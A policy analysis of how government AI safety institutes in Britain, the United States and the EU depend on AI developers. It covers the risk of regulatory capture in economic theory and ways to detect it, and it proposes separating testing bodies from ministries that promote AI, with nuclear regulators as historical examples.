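# Safeguards to Protect Government AI Safety Institutes from Capture by AI Developers

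## What AI safety institutes do and where they depend on developers

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that now have similar bodies, including France and Japan. Most of these institutes have no power over developers, the companies that train and release the models. They test a model because its developer agrees to give them access. They also rely on the same few developers for technical information and many of their recruits.

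That reliance raises concerns about capture, in which a public body's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public interest. Legislators and researchers have proposed safeguards against it, including a legal right to test models and inspection of one country's institute by another's. Judging these safeguards requires knowing how an institute works and where developers can influence its work.

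### Why governments built them

The British institute grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that began work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026). Ministers made the case for it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Developers ran most of the tests on the most advanced models themselves, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need knowledge that only a state holds, such as what would count as real help with a chemical weapon. Ministers also thought that a government that did not understand the technology would write bad rules for it.

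The department gave the institute the jobs of testing models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. It also said the institute would not regulate, declare any system "safe", or be responsible for the decision to release a model.

### Where the British, American and European bodies stand

UK AISI has kept those limits since it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and through its move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that the Prime Minister moved the institute from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when he shared out that department's work. In mid-2026 the institute reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell,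 signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November.

That letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. Burnham had the letter published the same day he spoke to Parliament about the risks. He also asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He could not require them to cooperate. Twelve days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release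 or disclosure of incidents, and does not oblige a developer to act when it disagrees with the institute about a risk.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in a weaker position. Called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the summer of 2026, put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times the size. No statute defines CAISI's duties, and nobody in the federal government or at the developers has to act on its findings.

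In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

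In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which put other agencies in charge of designing a new pre-release testing scheme. These are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. The agencies build a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA therefore has a large say in the standard and also decides which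 models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement.

How the agencies divide the testing in practice is less clear. The White House finalised the scheme in August but kept it private (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) still could not tell which models the scheme covers or whether it bars developers from sharing them with foreign governments. CAISI has continued testing, and Transformer expected it to have a role in the scheme. On paper, though, the security agencies lead, and CAISI's parent body is one of several offices they consult.

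The EU AI Office, by contrast, supervises general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) under the EU AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up for this purpose in 2024. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use the office to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, but that includes people who fund research and promote the use of AI as well as those who examine models.

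The AI Office is a regulator, and the other two are testers. A tester that finds a dangerous fault can report it to the developer, to ministers and, if the terms allow, to the public. A regulator can order the developer to fix the fault, and can punish the developer if it refuses.

A government can also have the power to block a model without giving its testers any say in the decision. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI apparently tested the technology days before it went offline, but Transformer traced the decision to a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders in which the test results seem to have had little influence.

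### A pre-deployment test from start to finish

A pre-deployment test is done before a developer releases a model. In an early case with a public report, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024.

It began with separate agreements that NIST had signed that summer with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which NIST would receive major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out other leading developers. The developer controls nearly everything at this step. It decides whether to sign and on what terms, and it can later withdraw without breaking any law.

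Institutes also depend on developers for access to models. The developer usually keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the institute sends its questions to a copy running on the developer's machines. The developer chooses both when testing starts and when the model is released, so it controls how long the institute has to test before release. It also chooses which version to hand over and whether testers get a copy with the safeguards switched off, which shows what the model could do for someone who broke them. If training continues after the hand-over, the institute may have tested a version that nobody will ever use.

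An institute has the most control over the tests themselves, because its staff choose the tasks and score the answers. The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up. But testers still depend on what the developer tells them. The developer knows how it trained the model, what its own staff found and what went wrong along the way, and testers without that knowledge may spend two weeks looking in the wrong place. The developer can also limit how many questions the institute puts to the model per hour. UK AISI has priority access to a large pool of public compute (the hardware and processing time needed to run models), but it can't use that compute to run a model whose weights it doesn't have.

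Next the developer reviews the findings and comments on them. This review is useful because the developer can spot testers' mistakes at once, and because a working method of bypassing the safeguards should stay private until someone has fixed them. But a developer can also use the review to argue over emphasis or to call an awkward passage a trade secret. The 2026 American scheme subjects the government's access to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms. No British statute governs the exchange, so an outsider who reads the final text cannot know what an earlier draft contained.

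An institute may publish its findings in its own report, as the British and American institutes did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Otherwise, the findings appear in the developer's system card, the document a company publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities and safety tests. In a system card, the company being tested chooses which findings to include and how to word them. The cards can still include unflattering results. Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

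The developer alone decides whether to release a model, unless a government intervenes by some other route. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, four weeks before the joint report came out on 19 November. The report found that testers could get round the model's safeguards in most of their attempts, though other developers' safeguards were about as easy to defeat at the time. The institutes had no power to block the release. That remains true in the United States under the 2026 order, which bars reading the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

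### What an institute needs and who can withhold it

Those steps create four of an institute's dependencies: access, information, compute and publication. Every test also depends on money, staff and political backing.

| What the institute needs | Who can withhold or shape it | Safeguard aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The developer, wherever access is voluntary | A legal right to test, with penalties for refusal |
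| Information on training, in-house tests and incidents | The developer | Legal duties to disclose, alongside the right to test |
| Compute | The developer, when the model runs only on its machines | Publicly owned compute that can run the model itself |
| Publication | The developer, through confidentiality terms; ministers | A legal right to publish findings |
| Money | Ministers and legislators; developers too, if they pay fees | Multi-year budgets reserved for testing, and rules on who pays |
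| Staff | Developers, who compete for the same people and pay more | Better pay, conflict-of-interest rules and limits on moves between institute and industry |
| Political backing | Ministers, and the companies that have their ear | Separation from the ministry that promotes AI, outside oversight, testing shared between countries, and peer review by other countries |

The dependence shown in the staff row is easy to underrate. In mid-2026 UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had formerly led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Leung gave up the post in September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also came from OpenAI. Such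 hiring seems hard to avoid, because an institute that refused it would be independent but would not be much use when so few people outside the developers have worked on models as large as theirs.

Political backing differs from the other rows because the threat can come from governments as well as developers. UK AISI lost early access to new American models for 17 days in September and October 2026 because the White House asked developers to hold them back, and the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing. A safeguard that makes an institute less dependent on developers by making it more dependent on ministers could leave it no better off.

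### Why an adviser is worth capturing

A captured regulator approves things it should stop. UK AISI has no power to approve things or give anyone orders, so the risk from its capture may be less obvious.

People trust a government AI safety institute's name. When a developer reports that the institute tested its model, customers and legislators learn that someone other than the seller has examined it. Many will take this as approval, however often the institute repeats that it does not certify anything as safe. This credibility helps the developer most when the findings are mild, and the developer also decides whether the institute sees the next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an operating model centred on keeping access to AI models before release. Even if no developer makes a threat, people who work this way have a standing reason to accept a late start, drop a test the developer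 dislikes or choose the gentler of two accurate phrases. An institute that appears to be coping may also weaken the case for a regulator, which would suit some developers.

There is no public evidence that UK AISI has softened a finding in this way. The vulnerabilities reported in the system cards and the blunt letter to Burnham are evidence that it hasn't, but weaker evidence than they look. Outsiders see only what the institute, the government and the developer have allowed to become public, and a finding the institute was persuaded to drop would not appear in either source.

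## How regulators are captured, and how capture could be detected

Outsiders can't see a finding that an institute has dropped, but they can ask who would have wanted it dropped and what that party could offer or threaten. Economists and lawyers have studied these questions for half a century, mostly in industries such as trucking, utilities and banking. Their theories describe regulators that can set prices or refuse licences, so they need some adjusting to fit an institute that tests and advises.

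### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He rejected the idea that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. An industry with enough political strength will try to use powers that only the state has, such as taxing, banning and excluding, to win subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. For example, when Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

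Voters put up with this because fighting it would take more effort than the savings are worth. Stigler put the cost to consumers of American quotas on imported oil at $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a person. Few people will study oil policy to save $25, but the companies that gain from the quotas have a strong reason to fund a campaign.

Stigler tested the idea on state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, and the railways, which were losing freight to trucks, wanted them tight. He found looser limits where more farms had trucks, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. These factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His other test, on when states began to license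 occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weak results, as he admitted. A later critique in ProMarket, an online economics publication, says he overclaimed and gives his most famous sentence as the main example. Scholars now treat his article as the founding text on regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out.

By the mid-1970s some consumer groups had become powerful, and regulators did not always side with business. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, credit Sam Peltzman's 1976 work with extending the theory to cover this. In Peltzman's account, officials arbitrate between competing interests and give the most to whichever group can apply the most pressure, which is not always the industry.

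Stigler described industries that wanted regulators to exclude competitors or set prices, and an AI safety institute can do neither. His point about attention still applies, because a developer has more reason than the public to follow what the institute writes. A bad report on its model may lose the developer customers, while the benefit of more critical wording is spread over millions of people who are unlikely to read it.

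### What silence is worth

Peltzman's model assumed that everyone had complete information. Laffont and Tirole dropped that assumption in a paper circulated in 1988 and published in 1991, so their theory better fits testers, whose only product is information.

The model has a monopoly, an agency that investigates it, and a Congress that sets the monopoly's terms and relies on what the agency reports. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. If they are low and Congress doesn't know it, the firm keeps the difference as profit. This profit, D, is what the firm stands to lose if Congress finds out. The agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low. It can then show Congress the proof or say that it found nothing, but it can't forge proof. If costs are high, the truth doesn't harm the firm, so the firm has no reason to interfere.

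The firm would spend up to D to keep the agency quiet, but some of the money is wasted on the way. Bribes carry legal risk, dinners are worth less to an official than their price in cash, and many officials dislike helping a private interest at all. Let L stand for this waste, so that the firm spends 1 + L for every unit of benefit that reaches the agency. The most it can deliver is then D/(1 + L). The agency resists if disclosure earns it a reward R at least that large:

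R ≥ D/(1 + L)

If the firm's stake is 100 and L is 1, the firm spends 2 to deliver 1, so it can offer at most 50, and a reward of 50 is enough to counter the offer. With the same stake and an L of 4, the firm spends 5 to deliver 1, so a reward of 20 is enough.

Under the inequality, a government can act against capture in three ways: it can shrink the stake, raise the cost of influence, or reward disclosure. Each has a drawback. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress shrinks the stake by moving the firm towards a contract that reimburses its costs. A low-cost firm then gains less by hiding its costs, but it also has less reason to cut them. Limits on regulators' later jobs in the industry raise the cost of influence but also deter recruits who know the industry. Rewards for disclosure use public money, so Congress pays only as much as the inequality requires.

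An AI developer's stake is the harm a bad finding would do it through lost customers, a delayed release or new legislation. That stake is probably smaller when the tester can only advise. If Parliament gave UK AISI the power to block a release and the stake rose from 100 to 1,000, the reward needed would rise from 50 to 500, with L at 1. An institute that gains powers therefore needs more protection. Testing by a second institute lowers the stake, because one institute's silence is worth little to a developer if another is likely to publish the same fault.

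Early access is harder to fit into Laffont and Tirole's theory, because they assume that influence always costs the firm more than the agency gains from it. Testers badly need early access to models, and granting it may cost a developer almost nothing. If each unit of value to the institute costs the developer only half a unit, then 1 + L is 0.5, and the reward needed rises to 200, or to the full value of the access if that is lower. Where access is voluntary, a developer may therefore have a cheaper means of influence than any in the original theory.

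The reward for reporting can also be negative. Laffont and Tirole note that Congress can abolish an agency, cut its budget or put it through an embarrassing investigation. If ministers punish an institute for its reports, or stop them, as the Trump administration stopped CAISI's in June 2026, the institute gains nothing by pressing an awkward finding, and a developer with any stake in hiding that finding can buy the institute's silence.

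The assumption about proof fits only part of an institute's work. Testers who find a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can demonstrate it to anyone. A finding of no dangerous ability is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how hard the testers looked. In the theory, the agency's budget determines its chance of finding proof, but real testers choose where to put their effort. An overstretched team may accept a developer's own results to save time, even if the developer offers it nothing in return.

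Competing interests can also push an agency in the same direction when its only secret choice is to stay quiet. In one of Laffont and Tirole's examples, people living near a polluting plant want it to produce less. The firm wants to hide its costs from Congress so that it can keep its profit. The residents also want the costs hidden, because Congress orders less output when it doesn't know them. The two pressures add up, whereas Peltzman's theory might lead one to expect them to cancel out. A developer that hopes for a mild report and a minister who hopes for that developer's investment could line up in the same way. The theory explains little about the minister, though, because Laffont and Tirole assume a Congress that wants only the general good, which they concede is an oversimplification.

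### Influence without a bargain

None of this covers an official who sincerely comes to agree with the industry. Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. Kwak argues that it can happen when regulators lean towards people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially.

The psychological evidence comes from experiments. In one, trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another, players in a bargaining game offered more money to players whom researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random. These are small effects in artificial settings, so they are only weak evidence that group loyalty or status influences banking rules.

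Kwak's stories from finance make the step easier to believe. When staff from a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010, an executive from another office introduced himself to someone he thought was from the bureau. The person, who actually worked for the bank's older regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak contrasts such people with officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often took the job because they wanted to protect the environment and expect their colleagues to want the same.

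An AI safety institute could resemble either pattern. Some of its staff join because they worry about AI, which should push them towards the environmental pattern. But many of them trained with the people in developers' safety teams, read the same papers and may work there later. They might hesitate to embarrass a safety team that seems to be doing its best and that its company could easily ignore. Disclosure forms would not show this hesitation, and rules on job moves, whose measured effects are mixed, would address only part of it.

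### How much proof a claim of capture needs

Kwak's chapter appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2014 volume edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. Under the volume's demanding definition, as Kwak quotes it, someone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest was, show that regulation repeatedly moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

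One of Kwak's examples shows how hard it is to identify capture. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This freed Citibank from California's law, because federal law let the bank follow the interest rules of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost. The regulator's decision looks like capture, but a fair-minded official could have believed that exempting banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper, or could simply have read the statute that way. Two years after the book came out, Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully conceded the problem of identification, writing that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient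 cause.

His argument is stronger for agencies that broke their own rules. During the financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital, which made the bank look sounder than it was and spared it some restrictions. That is much harder to defend as an honest view of the public interest, because the agency ignored an existing rule. AI institutes could apply this by committing in advance to a list of tests and a publication date. Any departure would then be visible, and somebody would have to explain it.

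Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak when regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm, and strong when the public would be better off without the regulation. They think most regulators, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and suspect strong capture is far less common. So proof that a developer had softened some of an institute's reports would not be a reason to close the institute. ProMarket makes a similar point about regulators in general and warns that capture is hard to measure.

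The distinction between weak and strong capture works a little differently for testers. A regulator's half-effective rule may still prevent half the harm, but a test report that omits the worst fault could be worse than no report if it makes customers and legislators less cautious. Weak capture of a tester could therefore become strong capture quite quickly, at least where people rely on the institute's reputation.

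### What experts say about AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked specialists how AI companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with experts at European or British organisations. The researchers did not invite anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

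Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes steering officials towards some risks and away from others, and choosing the measures by which everyone judges safety. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence on academics in ten, and information management, mostly withholding information, in nine. The status of company executives and engineers came up in seven, as did the media. Interviewees in only four counted donations and gifts as important at the time. One expert suggested that the many comments industry submitted on a risk framework from NIST, CAISI's parent body, might be a limited case of overwhelming officials with material.

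The channels at the top of that list would work on a body with no legal powers. A developer that persuades an institute to measure the wrong thing does not need to dispute the result. Money and obstruction, which are useful for influencing legislation, came up less often.

Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence the companies had. None suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes in finance. These answers are only moderately informative about AI safety institutes. The sample was small and not random, and the questions were about policymaking in general. The counts record how often experts named a channel of influence, which may have little to do with how well that channel works. The interviews also took place about nine months before the British and American institutes published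 their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the interviewees had little institute testing to judge.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety rules are especially open to capture. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes a similar case. It argues that public alarm makes strict rules popular, and that lawmakers know much less about AI than developers and so have to rely on their help when writing the rules. R Street borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's analogy of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because they gained customers. In AI, the Baptists are the sincere campaigners and the bootleggers are established developers, who can afford to comply with strict rules and expect smaller rivals to struggle to do so.

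Unlike a softened report, this kind of capture makes oversight stricter, because the industry gets rules that are too heavy for its competitors. R Street shows that developers have a motive, since competition is fierce and prices have fallen steeply, but it gives no example of an AI regulator captured in this way. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed using rules against competitors, and one of those thought that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars. At a testing institute, this kind of capture might show up as test standards that copy the largest developers' existing practice and that nobody else can afford to meet.

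R Street proposes letting private rule-makers compete for developers' business, which seems to bring back the capture it is meant to prevent. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the leading such proposals, developers would normally choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A strict certifier could then lose customers to a lenient one. A government institute that takes no fees from developers at least avoids this problem.

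### Telling capture from agreement and from political control

Some people who know regulation well think the word "capture" does more harm than good. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls it "a rather undisciplined political idea". Christine Todd Whitman, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, complained in her endorsement of Carpenter and Moss's book that people use the term to attack a regulation without trying to understand the science behind it. Wei and colleagues add that companies accuse one another of capture when it suits them.

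The objection has merit in AI testing. An institute and a developer examine the same model, often with similar methods, so they should often agree. A developer that complains about a test may be right. Close cooperation can also make companies behave better than constant confrontation does, as Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued about regulation generally.

The pressure may also come from ministers. A government that suppresses a report for diplomatic reasons, or because it dislikes the institute's director, is exercising political control. An independent institute should resist this, but it is not capture by a developer and needs different remedies. A legal right to test models, for example, does not stop a minister from blocking publication. Political control and capture can be hard to separate in practice, because companies can influence an agency through politicians, as Laffont and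 Tirole note.

With the right records, outsiders could often tell these explanations apart. A developer has a reason to interfere only with findings that hurt it, so if it has captured the institute, the records of those findings should look different from the records of favorable ones.

| What to compare | If a developer has bent the work | If ministers have | If the two sides simply share the evidence |
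|---|---|---|---|
| Time from last test to publication | Bad findings take longer, and the delay starts during the developer's review | Reports on several developers stall around a summit, an election or trade talks | Good and bad findings take about as long |
| Drafts before and after review | Conclusions soften after the developer's comments, with no new data | Conclusions soften after the ministry reads the draft | Edits correct errors, and the reasons are on file |
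| Tests planned and tests run | Tests vanish after one developer complains, and only for that developer | Whole subjects vanish for every developer | Testers drop a test for everyone because it didn't work |
| Treatment of different developers | Developers that could withdraw valuable access get milder reports | Companies that the government favours get milder reports | Differences in the reports match differences in the models |
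| Repeat tests by outsiders | Outsiders find worse faults | Outsiders find worse faults | Outsiders get much the same results |

None of these signs is enough to show capture on its own. An unfavourable report may take longer because the developer needs time to fix a dangerous fault before anyone describes it in public. Testers also have more to check when a model has serious faults. And an institute produces only a handful of reports on each developer, so a difference of a few weeks between favourable and unfavourable ones could easily be chance. Several signs that the institute favours the same developer would be much stronger evidence of capture.

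Some capture would not show up in the table. Testers who know what a developer dislikes may never propose the test, so there is no complaint, deleted paragraph or delay to record. Laffont and Tirole argue that most of the effect of collusion lies not in its visible cases but in the arrangements people make because they expect it. The best available check is probably to have people outside the institute draw up their own list of tests for each model and compare it with what the institute planned to run.

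All of this depends on records that an institute would have to start keeping before anything went wrong. It could file its test plan with an auditor before it receives the model, keep the draft it sends to the developer, and log every comment on the draft and what it did in response. The auditor could publish how many conclusions changed, in which direction and after whose comments, without releasing the technical details.

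The evidence about actual institutes is thin by comparison, and it points more clearly to control by governments than by developers. The clearest case is CAISI, where the removal of its head and the halt to its reports were both acts of political control. The reporting on these acts does not establish whether any developer asked for them. Some of UK AISI's published findings are critical, but neither its findings nor Wei and colleagues' interviews can show whether developers have influenced its reports. Firmly establishing or ruling out capture by developers would require the drafts, test plans and comments that institutes exchange with them in private.

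## Separating the testing body from the ministry that promotes AI

A government controls its AI safety institute most easily through the department that houses it, and that department often also wants AI developers to invest in the country, build data centres and hire people. Ministers get more public credit for a new data centre than for a test that delayed a product. If the same minister receives both the investment offer and the critical test report, he or she weighs one against the other in private.

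After the split, the ministry that promotes AI and the body that tests it will still disagree, but they will have to do so in letters and meetings. The ministry will no longer be able to replace the testing body's head or cut its budget.

In the United States, the Commerce Department does both jobs, and Transformer notes that its stated mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that when the department gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, it said the centre would be "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. This may simply be for convenience, since developers would rather deal with one office than several, but an office whose job is to be the companies' contact also has a reason to keep them willing to work with it.

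UK AISI spent its first two and a half years in the technology department, which also ran the government's plan for growth through AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make the institute an arm's-length body. The following July an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in the department, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, but her answer didn't mention the institute. The institute's later move to the Cabinet Office didn't give it a basis in statute either.

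### Four legal forms

A prime minister could make that move by announcement because the institute is legally just part of the civil service. Other legal forms would make the institute harder to move, redirect or close.

| Legal form | Who appoints and dismisses the head | Who sets the work programme | Who can abolish it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of a ministry | The department | Ministers, through senior officials | Ministers, without a vote | UK AISI; CAISI |
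| Executive agency | The department, usually after an open competition | The chief executive proposes a plan and ministers approve it | Ministers, usually without a vote | Britain's medicines regulator |
| Statutory body | Typically a minister appoints the board for fixed terms and can dismiss members only on grounds listed in the law | The board, within its legal duties and any directions the law lets ministers give | The legislature | Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation |
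| Independent commission | The president or prime minister appoints several members with the legislature's consent; the law limits the grounds for dismissal | A majority of the commissioners | The legislature | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority |

An executive agency may not be much safer than a unit of a ministry, although it looks more independent because it has its own name, accounts and chief executive. In August 2020, during the pandemic, Britain's health secretary announced in a speech that he was closing one, Public Health England.

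Changing an executive agency into a statutory body is the bigger step, because ministers then cannot abolish it without the legislature. But a law can also create an office and leave it entirely under a minister's control, as most of the American bills would.

### What the American bills would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, has advanced further than the others. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in late June 2026. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is the version that members took up that day and then amended. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the under secretary in charge of NIST, would appoint the director. The director would have no fixed term, no protection from dismissal, and no regulatory power. The whole section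 would expire after five years.

Under the bill, the Secretary "may" study moving CAISI out of NIST but doesn't have to, so Transformer overstates the bill when it reports that it calls for a study. Any study would compare only locations within the Commerce Department, although some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission to promote growth can conflict with safety.

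The committee did remove one way for developers to influence standards and guidelines. Six days before the substitute, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) still required the director to consult AI developers before publishing any of them. The substitute drops this requirement. Under it, the director must seek the views of private bodies, including small businesses, academics and nonprofits. Developers keep a consulting role in the centre's research on how to measure AI systems.

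The events of 2026 suggest that a law of this kind would do less to insulate CAISI from political influence than Transformer expects. Even under the bill, the White House could have removed Collin Burns after four days, and the administration could have stopped CAISI's reports, since the bill permits but does not require the director to publish them. The bill would prevent a Commerce Secretary from closing the centre with a memo, at least until the five years run out. It would also give the director a seat in any White House process on AI policy and a direct line to the National Security Council, which might have mattered when officials were arguing about Mythos and Fable.

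Other bills would put the work in different places:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties introduced in February, would also write CAISI into law within NIST, MeriTalk reported. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), it would have the centre develop voluntary standards with industry.
- A June discussion draft, Jay Obernolte's office's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would take CAISI out of NIST but leave it in Commerce under a director whom the Secretary appoints. Its list of purposes has the centre speed up the adoption of AI and also measure the national security risks of AI, so the draft would put the conflict of interest into the statute.
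- The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft in July, would give the main powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would write rules for developers and license the private organisations that audit them, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).
- A Senate bill from 2025 would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme, as the text on Congress.wiki shows.
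- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is unusual in creating a powerful regulator in a single line of its definitions. The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill never mentions CAISI. The Commerce Secretary would choose the new under secretary alone, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Senate confirmation is a modest safeguard, but it forces nominees to answer questions in public about their ties to developers.

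None of this is close to becoming law. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Three separations in other industries

Some regulators of nuclear power and offshore drilling also promoted the industries they were supposed to check. Governments broke up three of these regulators, with mixed results.

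In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and to license them. The promotional side controlled the money for safety research, so the licensing staff had to ask it for experiments. In 1965 scientists at the commission's Brookhaven laboratory updated an estimate of the damage from a large reactor accident. The new estimate was much worse than the one published in 1957, and the commission kept it from the public until 1973.

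A 1974 law abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Within two weeks of opening, the NRC ordered 23 reactors to shut down so that inspectors could look for cracked pipes. The old commission had sent a similar order to 21 reactors four months earlier, so the NRC's order is weak evidence that the split made the regulator more independent.

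The evidence of change is stronger in how the NRC handled research. The 1974 law gave it a research office. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the summary of a major reactor risk study, begun under the old commission, after outside reviewers found that the summary communicated the risks badly. The old commission, which had withheld the Brookhaven figures, would probably not have done this. But most of the NRC's first staff came from the old commission, and after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook still affected how the NRC regulated.

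Japan kept the two jobs together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Foreign reviewers asked Japan to clarify the agency's role in 2007. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that the agency had asked it in 2007 to arrange for people to ask friendly questions at a public meeting about a new reactor fuel.

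The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced that agency in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent and can remove them only on grounds listed in the law. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, which doesn't direct its decisions. Here too, most of the first staff came from the old agency, but the law restricted their return to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

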